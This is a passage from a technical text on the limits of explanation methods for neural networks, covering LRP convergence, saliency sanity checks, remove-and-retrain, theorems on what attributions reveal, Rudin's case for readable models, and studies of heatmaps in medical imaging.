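Sixt, Granz and Landgraf repeated the weight test on more methods in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). They found that a bug in the earlier code had kept the Guided Backprop maps identical even when the early layers were random, but confirmed that the maps do not change when the last layers are randomised. They also found that several forms of LRP, including the positive-only rule, fail the test, and explained why.

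The positive-only rule passes relevance down through one matrix per layer. Each column shows how one neuron's relevance is divided among the neurons below, and because the rule counts only positive contributions, no entry is negative. Applying these matrices in turn to the relevance at the output gives the heatmap. In the two-input network from the LRP section, with the input (2, 1), the columns are (⅔, ⅓) for h₁ and (1, 0) for h₂. Under LRP-0, the h₁ column is the same but the h₂ column is (2, −1).

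Suppose a deeper network had a stack of layers that all divided relevance in these proportions. One unit of relevance for class A enters at the first neuron at the top of the stack, and one unit for class B enters at the second. The table shows how much reaches the two neurons at the bottom.

| Layers passed | Positive-only, class A | Positive-only, class B | LRP-0, class A | LRP-0, class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
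| 1 | 0.667, 0.333 | 1.000, 0.000 | 0.667, 0.333 | 2.000, −1.000 |
| 2 | 0.778, 0.222 | 0.667, 0.333 | 1.111, −0.111 | −0.667, 1.667 |
| 3 | 0.741, 0.259 | 0.778, 0.222 | 0.519, 0.481 | 2.889, −1.889 |
| 5 | 0.749, 0.251 | 0.753, 0.247 | 0.255, 0.745 | 4.469, −3.469 |

After five layers, the positive-only rule gives practically the same explanation for both classes, because each layer divides the gap between them by three. Under LRP-0, each layer widens the gap by a third. The two positive-only explanations are the columns of the product matrix. Since they are nearly identical, the matrix is close to rank one, the case where all columns are multiples of one another. Any relevance entering at the top therefore produces nearly the same pattern at the bottom, and only its overall size can vary.

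Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one under fairly mild conditions. They illustrate the proof with a cone spanned by the columns of the first matrix. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with positive mixtures of themselves, which lie inside the cone. The cone narrows with every layer toward a single direction. If a matrix has negative entries, the columns can leave the cone.

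On VGG-16, the positive-only heatmaps of one photograph were almost identical for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The researchers also sent pairs of random relevance vectors down from the last layer and measured the angle between the two results. For every modified rule except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, the results ended up pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, though one variant of LRP converged less on VGG-16.

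The proof covers the positive-only rule and the other non-negative rules of deep Taylor decomposition, such as the w² rule. In the experiments, the problem also affected the alpha-beta rule with the common setting α = 2 and β = −1. With α = 5 and β = −4, it was still considerable on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and the maps also became rather noisy. LRP-0 avoids the problem because it equals gradient times input on ReLU networks, and adding a small ε barely changes the result. Whether the gamma rule is affected depends on γ. In the example above, the two explanations converge whenever γ exceeds ¼.

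Combining rules helps only partly. With LRP-0 in the top layers of VGG-16 and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below, the top layers could brighten or darken whole regions of the heatmap but not change the detail within them. On ResNet-50, the combination did not solve the problem. The Atari heatmaps described earlier came mostly from the positive-only rule, so the supporting evidence from watching the games is important.

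SHAP avoids this fault. KernelSHAP compares the model's outputs, so any layer that affects the output also affects the comparison. DeepSHAP passes scores back through the layers, but it inherits a rule from DeepLIFT that lets positive and negative scores mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing from DeepLIFT, its maps converged as well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepSHAP's maps change when the weights are random.

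The matrix argument does not apply to Guided Backprop, which is not linear. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose an explanation that covers both Guided Backprop and the methods the matrix argument addresses. A ReLU neuron without a bias is active only if its weight vector points within 90 degrees of the input. If a method adds up the weight vectors of active neurons using only positive coefficients, the sum points roughly in the direction of the input. For a network with one hidden layer of very many random neurons, they prove that the heatmap approximates the original picture. They conclude that these maps show which input information the network used and do not score the inputs. If so, a map made with only positive coefficients can't be expected to show why a network chose one class over another.

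### What the randomisation test can establish

Several of LRP's developers have disputed the use of the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, begin with the structural similarity index, the usual measure of whether two heatmaps A and B look alike. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C₂ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that drew its scores at random would therefore pass with an excellent result. Gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success.

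Randomising a network from the top layer down also changes it less than it might seem. Neurons in the intact lower layers that respond strongly to an image will usually still dominate the random layers above them. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of equal size, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of such a network, its class scores still correlated strongly with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should have changed little.

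They then replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the score fell further when the patches were chosen by Guided Backprop or several forms of LRP than when they were chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. This ranking of the methods was nearly the reverse of the one from the randomisation test.

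These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, and Binder and colleagues accept the randomisation test as a yes-or-no check. But the objections don't apply to the comparison of the cat and spaniel maps, which used a trained network without randomisation. Doing well on the blurring test also doesn't show that a map explains the class, because ImageNet photographs usually contain one main object, and a map that highlights it will include patches that matter whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

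Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trace part of the problem to those photographs. If a handwritten digit is the only thing in the picture, the correct heatmap highlights the digit, and a random network's heatmap may well do the same, so similar maps are weak evidence about the method. They built tasks in which the most visible object is not necessarily the right one to highlight. In one, they paired an image from a group that included espresso with one from a group that included baboons, and trained a network to name only the first. The gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one.

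Guided Backprop therefore does not ignore the model completely. However, the evidence consists of example images, and a method that responds to the model on specially built tasks may still fail on ordinary photographs. Since both methods pass on suitable tasks, Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that the check may be too weak to choose between them. The survey *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) likewise treats passing as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, and recommends several random runs in case two maps are alike by chance.

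Auditors have nevertheless adopted the idea. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, requires documentation of a test showing that an explanation method gives insight into the model. Its example is retraining the model on shuffled labels and comparing the heatmaps. The catalogue also requires a justification for the choice of test data, which auditors should probably read most closely, given Yona and Greenfeld's results. Failing the test is a strong reason to reject a method for the application in question, but passing it shows only that the heatmap depends on the model to some extent.

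### Deleting the features that score highest

Blurring patches is one form of a much older test. If an explanation is right, deleting the features it ranks highest should damage the prediction more than deleting others. But a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues measured how much this matters by deleting 90% of the pixels of ImageNet images at random. The accuracy of a network trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on the damaged images reached 63.53%, so those images still contained most of the useful information.

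Their remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on what remains and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates better explanations. They tested 18 methods and variants on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. The gradient, Guided Backprop and integrated gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. Averaging the squared gradients of noisy copies did far better than chance, but SmoothGrad, which averages them without squaring, did worse than a single estimate.

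Retraining creates a new problem because the new network is not the one that made the decisions. In the earlier model, f = x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁, so an explanation that attributes the output entirely to x₁ is correct. But if someone deletes x₁ and retrains, the new model uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, which makes the correct explanation appear worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide importance this way, and they measure accuracy at several levels of deletion to detect when the last copy disappears.

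ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the deleted region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of each picture in a set of bird photographs. The retrained network was right 71% of the time when they deleted random pixels and 28% when they deleted a single random rectangle of the same area, though neither choice used any information about a model. They then blurred heatmaps from several methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. ROAD is a variant of ROAR meant to correct such distortions.

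They also give an example small enough to check by hand. Each picture has two pixels, which are 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals the first pixel. Depending on the model, half of the maps rank the first pixel top and half rank the second, so deleting the top-ranked pixel removes the information about the label only half the time. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel top, deletion always removes that information. The maps then score perfectly, although they no longer depend on the model.

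This complicates comparisons between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that deleting up to 70% of the pixels of small photographs in the order given by DeepSHAP or integrated gradients did not reduce accuracy after retraining, whereas deleting them in Grad-CAM's order did. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smooth maps. When they smoothed the maps of their own method, it performed as well as Grad-CAM.

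In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose measuring stability instead. Their index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between an explanation and the ones obtained after small changes, such as noise in the input, a redundant feature or a minor update of the model. They report widespread failures for SHAP and integrated gradients. However, a method that always returned the same explanation would score a perfect 1, so the index can reward the insensitivity that the randomisation test is designed to detect. Sengupta and colleagues intend the index to complement faithfulness tests.

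### A system whose equations are known

Researchers can avoid deletion altogether if they know what the answer should be. Higgs and colleagues used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified description of convection in a fluid that meteorologists use to study chaos. Its state consists of three numbers, which change according to

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state a quarter of a time unit ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance in new data. They then calculated from the equations alone how each number truly affects the future state.

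There was no single true explanation, so the study used three references. The one for sensitivity was the derivative of the future state. The one for methods such as LRP multiplied that derivative by the current state, and the one for integrated gradients and SHAP averaged the derivative along a line from a baseline. Each kind of method came closest to its own reference. For the attribution methods, the sizes of the scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference (excluding positive-only LRP), but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Signs were less informative because they agreed in 65% to 76% of cases even with a mismatched reference.

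Within LRP, the epsilon and gamma rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, against 0.68 for the positive-only rule. Higgs and colleagues had used the positive-only rule in just one layer, so repeated matrix products cannot explain the lower correlation, and discarding the negative contributions once was enough to produce it. Because there were only three inputs, they could compute SHAP's Shapley values exactly. With the average state as the baseline, these values largely agreed with integrated gradients. Both methods rely partly on states the system never visits.

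Each reference applies a method's own formula to the true equations, so a good match shows that the method and the network together reproduce that quantity, but not that it is the quantity a reader needs. A poor match is also ambiguous, because the references describe the physical system and not the network. The gradient, by definition, describes the network's local behaviour exactly. Where it differs from the physical derivative, the network has learned something wrong and the explanation accurately reflects that error.

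For six of the seven methods, the match was unexpectedly worst in the calm regions of the system, where the network's forecasts tended to be most accurate. Small errors don't grow there, so a network can predict well while depending on its inputs in the wrong way. Accurate predictions in a region are therefore no evidence that an explanation there is physically right.

Such references cannot be computed for loan repayment because no equations govern it. A lender could invent applicants who repay according to a known rule and check whether SHAP recovers that rule, but it would have to train another network on them. A good result would show that SHAP can work on data of that kind, but not whether its explanation of a particular real refusal is faithful to the model that produced the refusal.

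## What one explained decision reveals about the rest of the model

People who receive an explanation of one decision usually draw conclusions about inputs it did not cover. An applicant who learns that debt lowered their score will expect a better score after repaying some of it. A regulator may expect the lender to treat similar applicants the same way. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove that common kinds of explanation support no such conclusions unless the recipient already knows that the model is fairly simple. Their proofs assume that the provider is honest and computes the explanation exactly, so honesty and more computing time would not remove the problem.

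### Two sets of possible models

The definition works by elimination. Let F be all the models that the recipient considers possible, for example all decision trees. The decision on case x₀ already excludes some of them, and the explanation E may exclude more:

F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀),

F_explain = all g in F_predict with E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀).

An explanation is non-trivial if F_explain is smaller than F_predict by at least one model, which is a weak requirement. A decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient excludes only the trees with a threshold exactly at the applicant's values.

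An informative explanation must also limit how the model could treat other people. To test this, we draw n other cases at random and list every combination of outputs that the models in F_predict could give them, then do the same for F_explain. The explanation is informative if, for large enough n, F_explain has a positive probability of allowing fewer combinations than F_predict.

An explanation of one decision can be faithful without revealing anything about the rest of the model. One that merely repeats the output is faithful, but it rules out no model that would give the same output. How much an explanation reveals also depends on what the recipient already knows. The gradient of a linear model, together with one output, determines the whole function, but someone who already knew the weights would learn nothing from it.

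### The same output and the same slope

Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and has a score of 0.40, and the explanation is that the score rises by 0.02 for each extra £1,000. If the model is linear, an income of £40,000 would give a score of 0.60. But if the person reading the explanation knows only that the score is a smooth function of income, the score at £40,000 could be anything.

Any smooth curve that passes through 0.40 at £30,000 can be adjusted to have the reported slope there without changing its output for any other sampled case. We choose a window around £30,000 narrow enough to contain none of the other cases. Inside it, we replace the curve with a piece that passes through the same point with the reported slope, and we join the ends smoothly. The new curve matches both the decision and the explanation. This works for any finite sample, so the reported slope doesn't rule out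 any set of outputs for the other cases.

A limit on the slope does not make the explanation more informative about other incomes. If the score never changes by more than 0.05 per £1,000, the score at £35,000 must lie between 0.15 and 0.65, but that follows from the limit and the decision, without the explanation. A gently falling curve can still turn upwards for a fraction of a penny around £30,000 and then return to its old course without ever being steep. It only needs high curvature, meaning that it changes direction abruptly.

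Limiting the curvature as well makes the gradient informative. If the slope cannot change by more than β per unit of distance, then at distance d the output differs from the straight-line forecast by at most βd²/2. If β is 0.001 and income is measured in thousands of pounds, the score at £35,000 must lie between 0.4875 and 0.5125. At £45,000 the range is wider, from 0.5875 to 0.8125. The recipient needs to know the limit to calculate these ranges. Günther and colleagues also show that a lender could supply the limit with the explanation, by stating a radius around the applicant within which the slope changes no faster than a given rate.

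### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

SHAP uses inputs further from the applicant than the gradient does, because it runs the model on mixtures of the applicant's feature values and other people's. But apart from the average output, marginal SHAP scores depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, a randomly chosen person almost never shares one. A tree of unlimited depth can put each person who shares no value with the applicant in a tiny separate leaf and give them any output without changing the applicant's SHAP scores.

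Even in an additive model, where SHAP recovers exactly what each feature contributed, knowing what an income of £30,000 contributed does not reveal what £31,000 would contribute if the curve for income can jump anywhere. An explanation reveals more about a decision tree if the tree's depth is limited. A tree of depth three, for example, has at most eight leaves, and once a sample of other people has used them all, the tree can no longer be changed to match arbitrary SHAP scores.

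The proof applies only to continuous features, but many lending records consist of coarse categories. SHAP is informative for functions on a fixed grid of categories if every combination occurs. It can become uninformative again if two features always match, because the scores then depend partly on combinations that no real person has.

An anchor is an if-then rule that nearly guarantees the decision. A rule with 95% precision can have exceptions, and in a deep tree these could include any finite number of people who satisfy it. A rule without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth.

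Some counterfactuals also reveal more than others about the model's other decisions. If an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, the lender might still refuse someone with £46,000. If £45,000 is the nearest input that changes the decision, every nearer input leads to a refusal, but search software rarely guarantees that it has found the nearest one. A lender could instead report the score at £45,000. If that score is 0.10 above the approval threshold and cannot change by more than 0.05 per £1,000 of income, the lender would also approve all incomes between £43,000 and £47,000.

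| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even with limited slope | slope and curvature are limited |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | the model is a tree of any depth |
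| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | depth is limited, or the rate of change is limited and the recipient learns the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | the model is a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so a regulator with SHAP scores for a thousand refusals could not rule out with certainty any pattern of decisions on the next thousand applicants. Günther and colleagues leave open what one could conclude with high probability.

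The definition also leaves out what an explanation shows about one chosen input, because a random sample would almost never include that input. Yet it may be the only input that matters to a loan applicant whose income the lender recorded wrongly. A counterfactual showing the model's decision at the correct income settles the dispute, however the model behaves on other inputs.

### When a score is no better than a guess

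Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, start from particular tasks. Someone seeking recourse wants to know whether raising a feature would raise the output. A developer looking for faults wants to know whether the output responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Their theorem has four premises:

1. The method is complete, so the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline.
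2. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
3. Part of the baseline lies outside the range of values that the question is about.
4. The class of models is rich. It includes models that behave in any specified way within that range and consist of straight pieces outside it.

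SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear. ReLU networks are rich enough because a sufficiently large one can reproduce any continuous function made of straight pieces.

It follows that no test based only on a feature's scores can reliably tell one behaviour, "rising", from another, "falling". The test's worst success rate over all rising models and its worst success rate over all falling models add up to at most 1. A coin toss also achieves a total of 1, because it is right half the time for each behaviour.

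The reason can be seen in models with one feature, where any method that satisfies completeness must score that feature as the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. The table compares three such models for an input of 1 and a baseline of 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
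| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | −2 |

A and B have the same score, but raising the input raises the output of A and lowers that of B. A and C behave identically from 0.5 upwards, yet their scores have opposite signs. The score depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, and a flexible model can behave differently there than near the input. Kumar and colleagues had already given an example in which a positive SHAP score accompanied an output that could only fall. The theorem shows that a rising and a falling model exist for every possible score.

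LRP does not meet the premises. Its scores add up to the output itself, or to less if the biases absorb some of it, and the user does not choose a baseline. LRP-0 is linear on ReLU networks because it equals gradient times input there, but other rules need not be. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂) outputs x₁ for positive inputs. For the input (2, 1), the positive-only rule gives x₂ a score of ⅔, but a linear and complete method would have to give it zero.

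LRP is not necessarily reliable just because this theorem doesn't apply to it. LRP-0 gives the inputs of A, B and C scores of 1, −1 and 1, so it distinguishes rising from falling for very small changes. But anyone who knows the input can compute these scores from the gradient, so they reveal no more about other cases than the gradient does. The other LRP rules depend on a network's weights as well as the function it computes, and neither set of theorems covers them. The positive-only rule also loses information from the upper layers.

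### Running the model on the case in question

Running each model once answers the recourse question, as the table's column for 1.1 shows. This direct query measures the output at the input the person is asking about, whereas an attribution condenses outputs from many inputs, some of them far from that one, into one number per feature.

Checking a whole range takes more runs, and a guarantee again requires a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose a score cannot change by more than 0.05 per £1,000, and an auditor wants to know whether it moves by at least 0.1 anywhere in the next £20,000 of income. If it does, the move takes at least £2,000, so the score differs from its starting value over at least a tenth of the range. Each run at a random income in the range then has at least a 10% chance of detecting a difference, and 44 runs have at least a 99% chance. Ten evenly spaced runs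 would be certain to detect one. If the model ignores income, no run will show a change, so the auditor cannot wrongly conclude that it uses income.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for random queries, but their impossibility result for SHAP still holds under the same limit on the rate of change. They estimate that about 20,000 random queries, each one run of the model, would be enough to check ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. A single KernelSHAP explanation in the German Credit experiment took about 100,000 runs, because it combined 1,024 coalitions with 100 background cases. But the number of queries needed for the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so checking a whole photograph this way is infeasible.

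Querying the model also requires access and a question to ask. A loan applicant usually lacks access, but the lender can run the query on request. Deciding what to ask is harder, and an attribution may help with that.

### From worst cases to trained networks

Both sets of theorems concern guarantees over a whole class of models. Training does not pick a network at random from those its architecture can represent, and a particular network may be smooth enough for its gradient to be a good guide. The theorems show that an explanation alone cannot establish this, but not how often explanations mislead.

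Bilodeau and colleagues tested typical networks, training ten on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of small images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, perhaps because those networks were fairly simple. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

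The questions in this experiment concerned small changes, which favours methods that examine the model near the input. SHAP instead measures a feature's contribution relative to an average case. For images, the questions concerned individual pixels, although people who read heatmaps look at regions. The results still count against using SHAP to advise a refused applicant, who needs to know whether to raise or lower a feature.

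These limits are compatible with attribution's practical successes. The horse classifier's heatmap only raised a suspicion about the source tag, which the researchers confirmed by querying the model directly with edited pictures. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a similar case for post-hoc methods in science, as approximate sources of hypotheses that researchers must then test, but it assumes that the researchers can access the model. Günther and colleagues likewise accept uninformative explanations for debugging, where an unjustified conclusion may do little harm. A person affected by a decision can rarely run the test that would expose an unjustified conclusion.

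### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for such decisions. She argues that "explanations must be wrong" because a perfectly faithful explanation would be equal to the model, making the model unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the recipient can't tell which.

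An explanation that imitates a model may rely on different features from the model itself. For example, the news organisation ProPublica approximated the COMPAS recidivism tool with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. This argument does not apply to a SHAP score, which can answer a narrow question exactly. Günther's results are a better objection to SHAP, because even an exact answer may reveal nothing about other cases.

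Her case against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability is stronger. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, readable models performed as well as black boxes.

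A short list is also easier to contest. If clerks enter each factor wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others, a form with 130 factors has a 73% chance of containing at least one error, while a form with three has a 3% chance. The rules are the whole model, so anyone can work out what it predicts for any other person. The rules may still be unjust. They predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age and record. But a defendant can see this and object.

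Rudin attributes such results to model multiplicity. If a dataset allows many models that are about equally accurate, at least one of them is probably simple. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova and colleagues, 2023) traces this to chance in the outcomes. When identical borrowers sometimes repay and sometimes default, no model, however complex, can predict which of them will default. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the argument requires enough noise and a simple class of models that can approximate the complex one well. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) makes an exception for labels that a complicated function determines without noise. Predicting reoffending or loan repayment fits the argument, while recognising a horse in a photograph is much closer to the exception.

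Readable models for tables also have drawbacks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very short models took significantly longer to train. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) made only part of a model readable, changing the last step of a large pretrained model so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. The modified model performed on par with existing models on 55 datasets. A refused loan applicant could see which earlier borrowers had the most weight, but an opaque network still determines which borrowers count as similar.

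The same limitation affects readable networks for images. Rudin describes one that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and adds up the similarities. These comparisons are the model's actual calculation, and its accuracy is close to that of the network it came from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) calls such networks equally accurate. However, the network has learned its own measure of similarity, and a reader can't see why it treats two heads as alike.

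*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of more than 33,000 named concepts to a language model with eight billion parameters. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from this layer. In the experiments, the layer reduced performance only slightly, and the loss did not grow with scale. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. But part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts, and the layers that decide which concepts are active remain opaque.

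Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning, just as human experts' explanations are often useful without reproducing their own. They cite an experiment in which heatmaps improved radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions by 4.7 percentage points. An average gain like this is a good reason for a hospital to use heatmaps, but it does not give a patient grounds to dispute a particular diagnosis.

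Rudin's proposed rule would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions only if a readable model performs equally well. She expects the rule to prevent the sale of opaque recidivism models and possibly opaque credit-scoring models. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so that a regulator could see how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds.

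## Medical images: whether heatmaps help doctors catch a faulty model

Human oversight of an AI system assumes that the person in charge will notice a bad decision and overrule it, and an explanation should make this easier. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Medicine is a good place to test the assumption because researchers often know the correct diagnosis, whereas nobody can know whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid.

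### Faults that researchers found with heatmaps

Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, trained networks to detect tumours in microscope images of stained tissue, and used LRP to expose three kinds of bias. One came from a set of 2,116 breast tissue images whose labels described only the cell in the centre. The network learned to concentrate on the centre and sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. It still did well on the test images, which had the same kind of labels. Training on random crops, which moved the labelled cell away from the centre, improved the area under the ROC curve by 5%. (This area, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.)

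For the second bias, the researchers put a 5-by-5-pixel square, close in colour to the stain, in the corner of every cancer image. A network trained on these images reached 100% test accuracy, and its heatmaps showed that it relied on the square. For the third, they left dead tissue out of the training data. The network then mistook large parts of dead tissue in new images for cancer, and the heatmaps showed where.

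The heatmaps showed each fault with only one or a few images and no new labelled dataset. But the researchers had created two of the faults and deliberately strengthened the third, so they knew what to look for. Delzer and Bender's attempts to find shortcuts with SpRAy suggest that the search is much harder without that knowledge.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks with faults that nobody had planted. Other researchers had reported that such networks could detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays, but DeGrave and colleagues found that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. Some heatmaps emphasised the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the markers that distinguish left from right (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

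Heatmaps were only part of this investigation. The researchers had already seen performance drop on new datasets, and they also edited X-rays by hand and used generative networks to transform them. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that some of the heatmaps highlighted medically relevant areas, so a doctor who saw only one of those would have had no warning that the model was faulty.

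### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

A doctor who checks a heatmap compares it with where the disease should be. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison systematically for seven methods, including LRP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays for reference. Other radiologists marked the same findings, which showed how closely experts agree.

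The researchers measured overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover, and hit rate, how often the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the reference outline. Grad-CAM was the best heatmap method overall, but in the July 2022 version of the preprint its overlap was on average 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) and consolidation.

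The gap was largest for lung lesions, which are often small. The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM's low resolution is part of the reason. Its grid of 14 by 14 cells covers an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is over 140 pixels wide.

When a heatmap doesn't match a radiologist's outline, the model, the heatmap or both may be at fault. Suppose a network detects a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heatmap will highlight the tube instead of the outlined area, and this mismatch is the warning a doctor needs. But if the network relies on the lung and the heatmap is unfaithful or too coarse, the match will also be poor, and a hospital might reject a sound model. Saporta and colleagues could not tell these cases apart and concluded that heatmaps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

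The ambiguity was clearest for support devices, such as tubes and wires. The network recognised them with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the heatmap fell on them only 35.7% of the time. Editing the devices out of the X-rays would help show whether the network used them, but a doctor reading a scan can't run that test.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Testing whether heatmaps help people catch errors requires an experiment with people. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary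 disease was to be a cause.

Each participant assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely for any patient aged 80 or over. Another always rated heart failure as highly likely for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, according to a copy of the trial registration on Syfrah. To produce heatmaps for the pneumonia model, the researchers trained a network to predict age and presented it to participants as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

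Without AI, the participants' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows changes from this baseline in percentage points.

| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

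With the biased model, participants who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may therefore have done slight harm, or they may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that heatmaps did not mitigate the damage. This fairly describes what they observed, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left participants about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

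With the standard model, the two groups differed by only 1.5 points, which is small compared with the width of the intervals, so the table does not prove that heatmaps help when the model is good.

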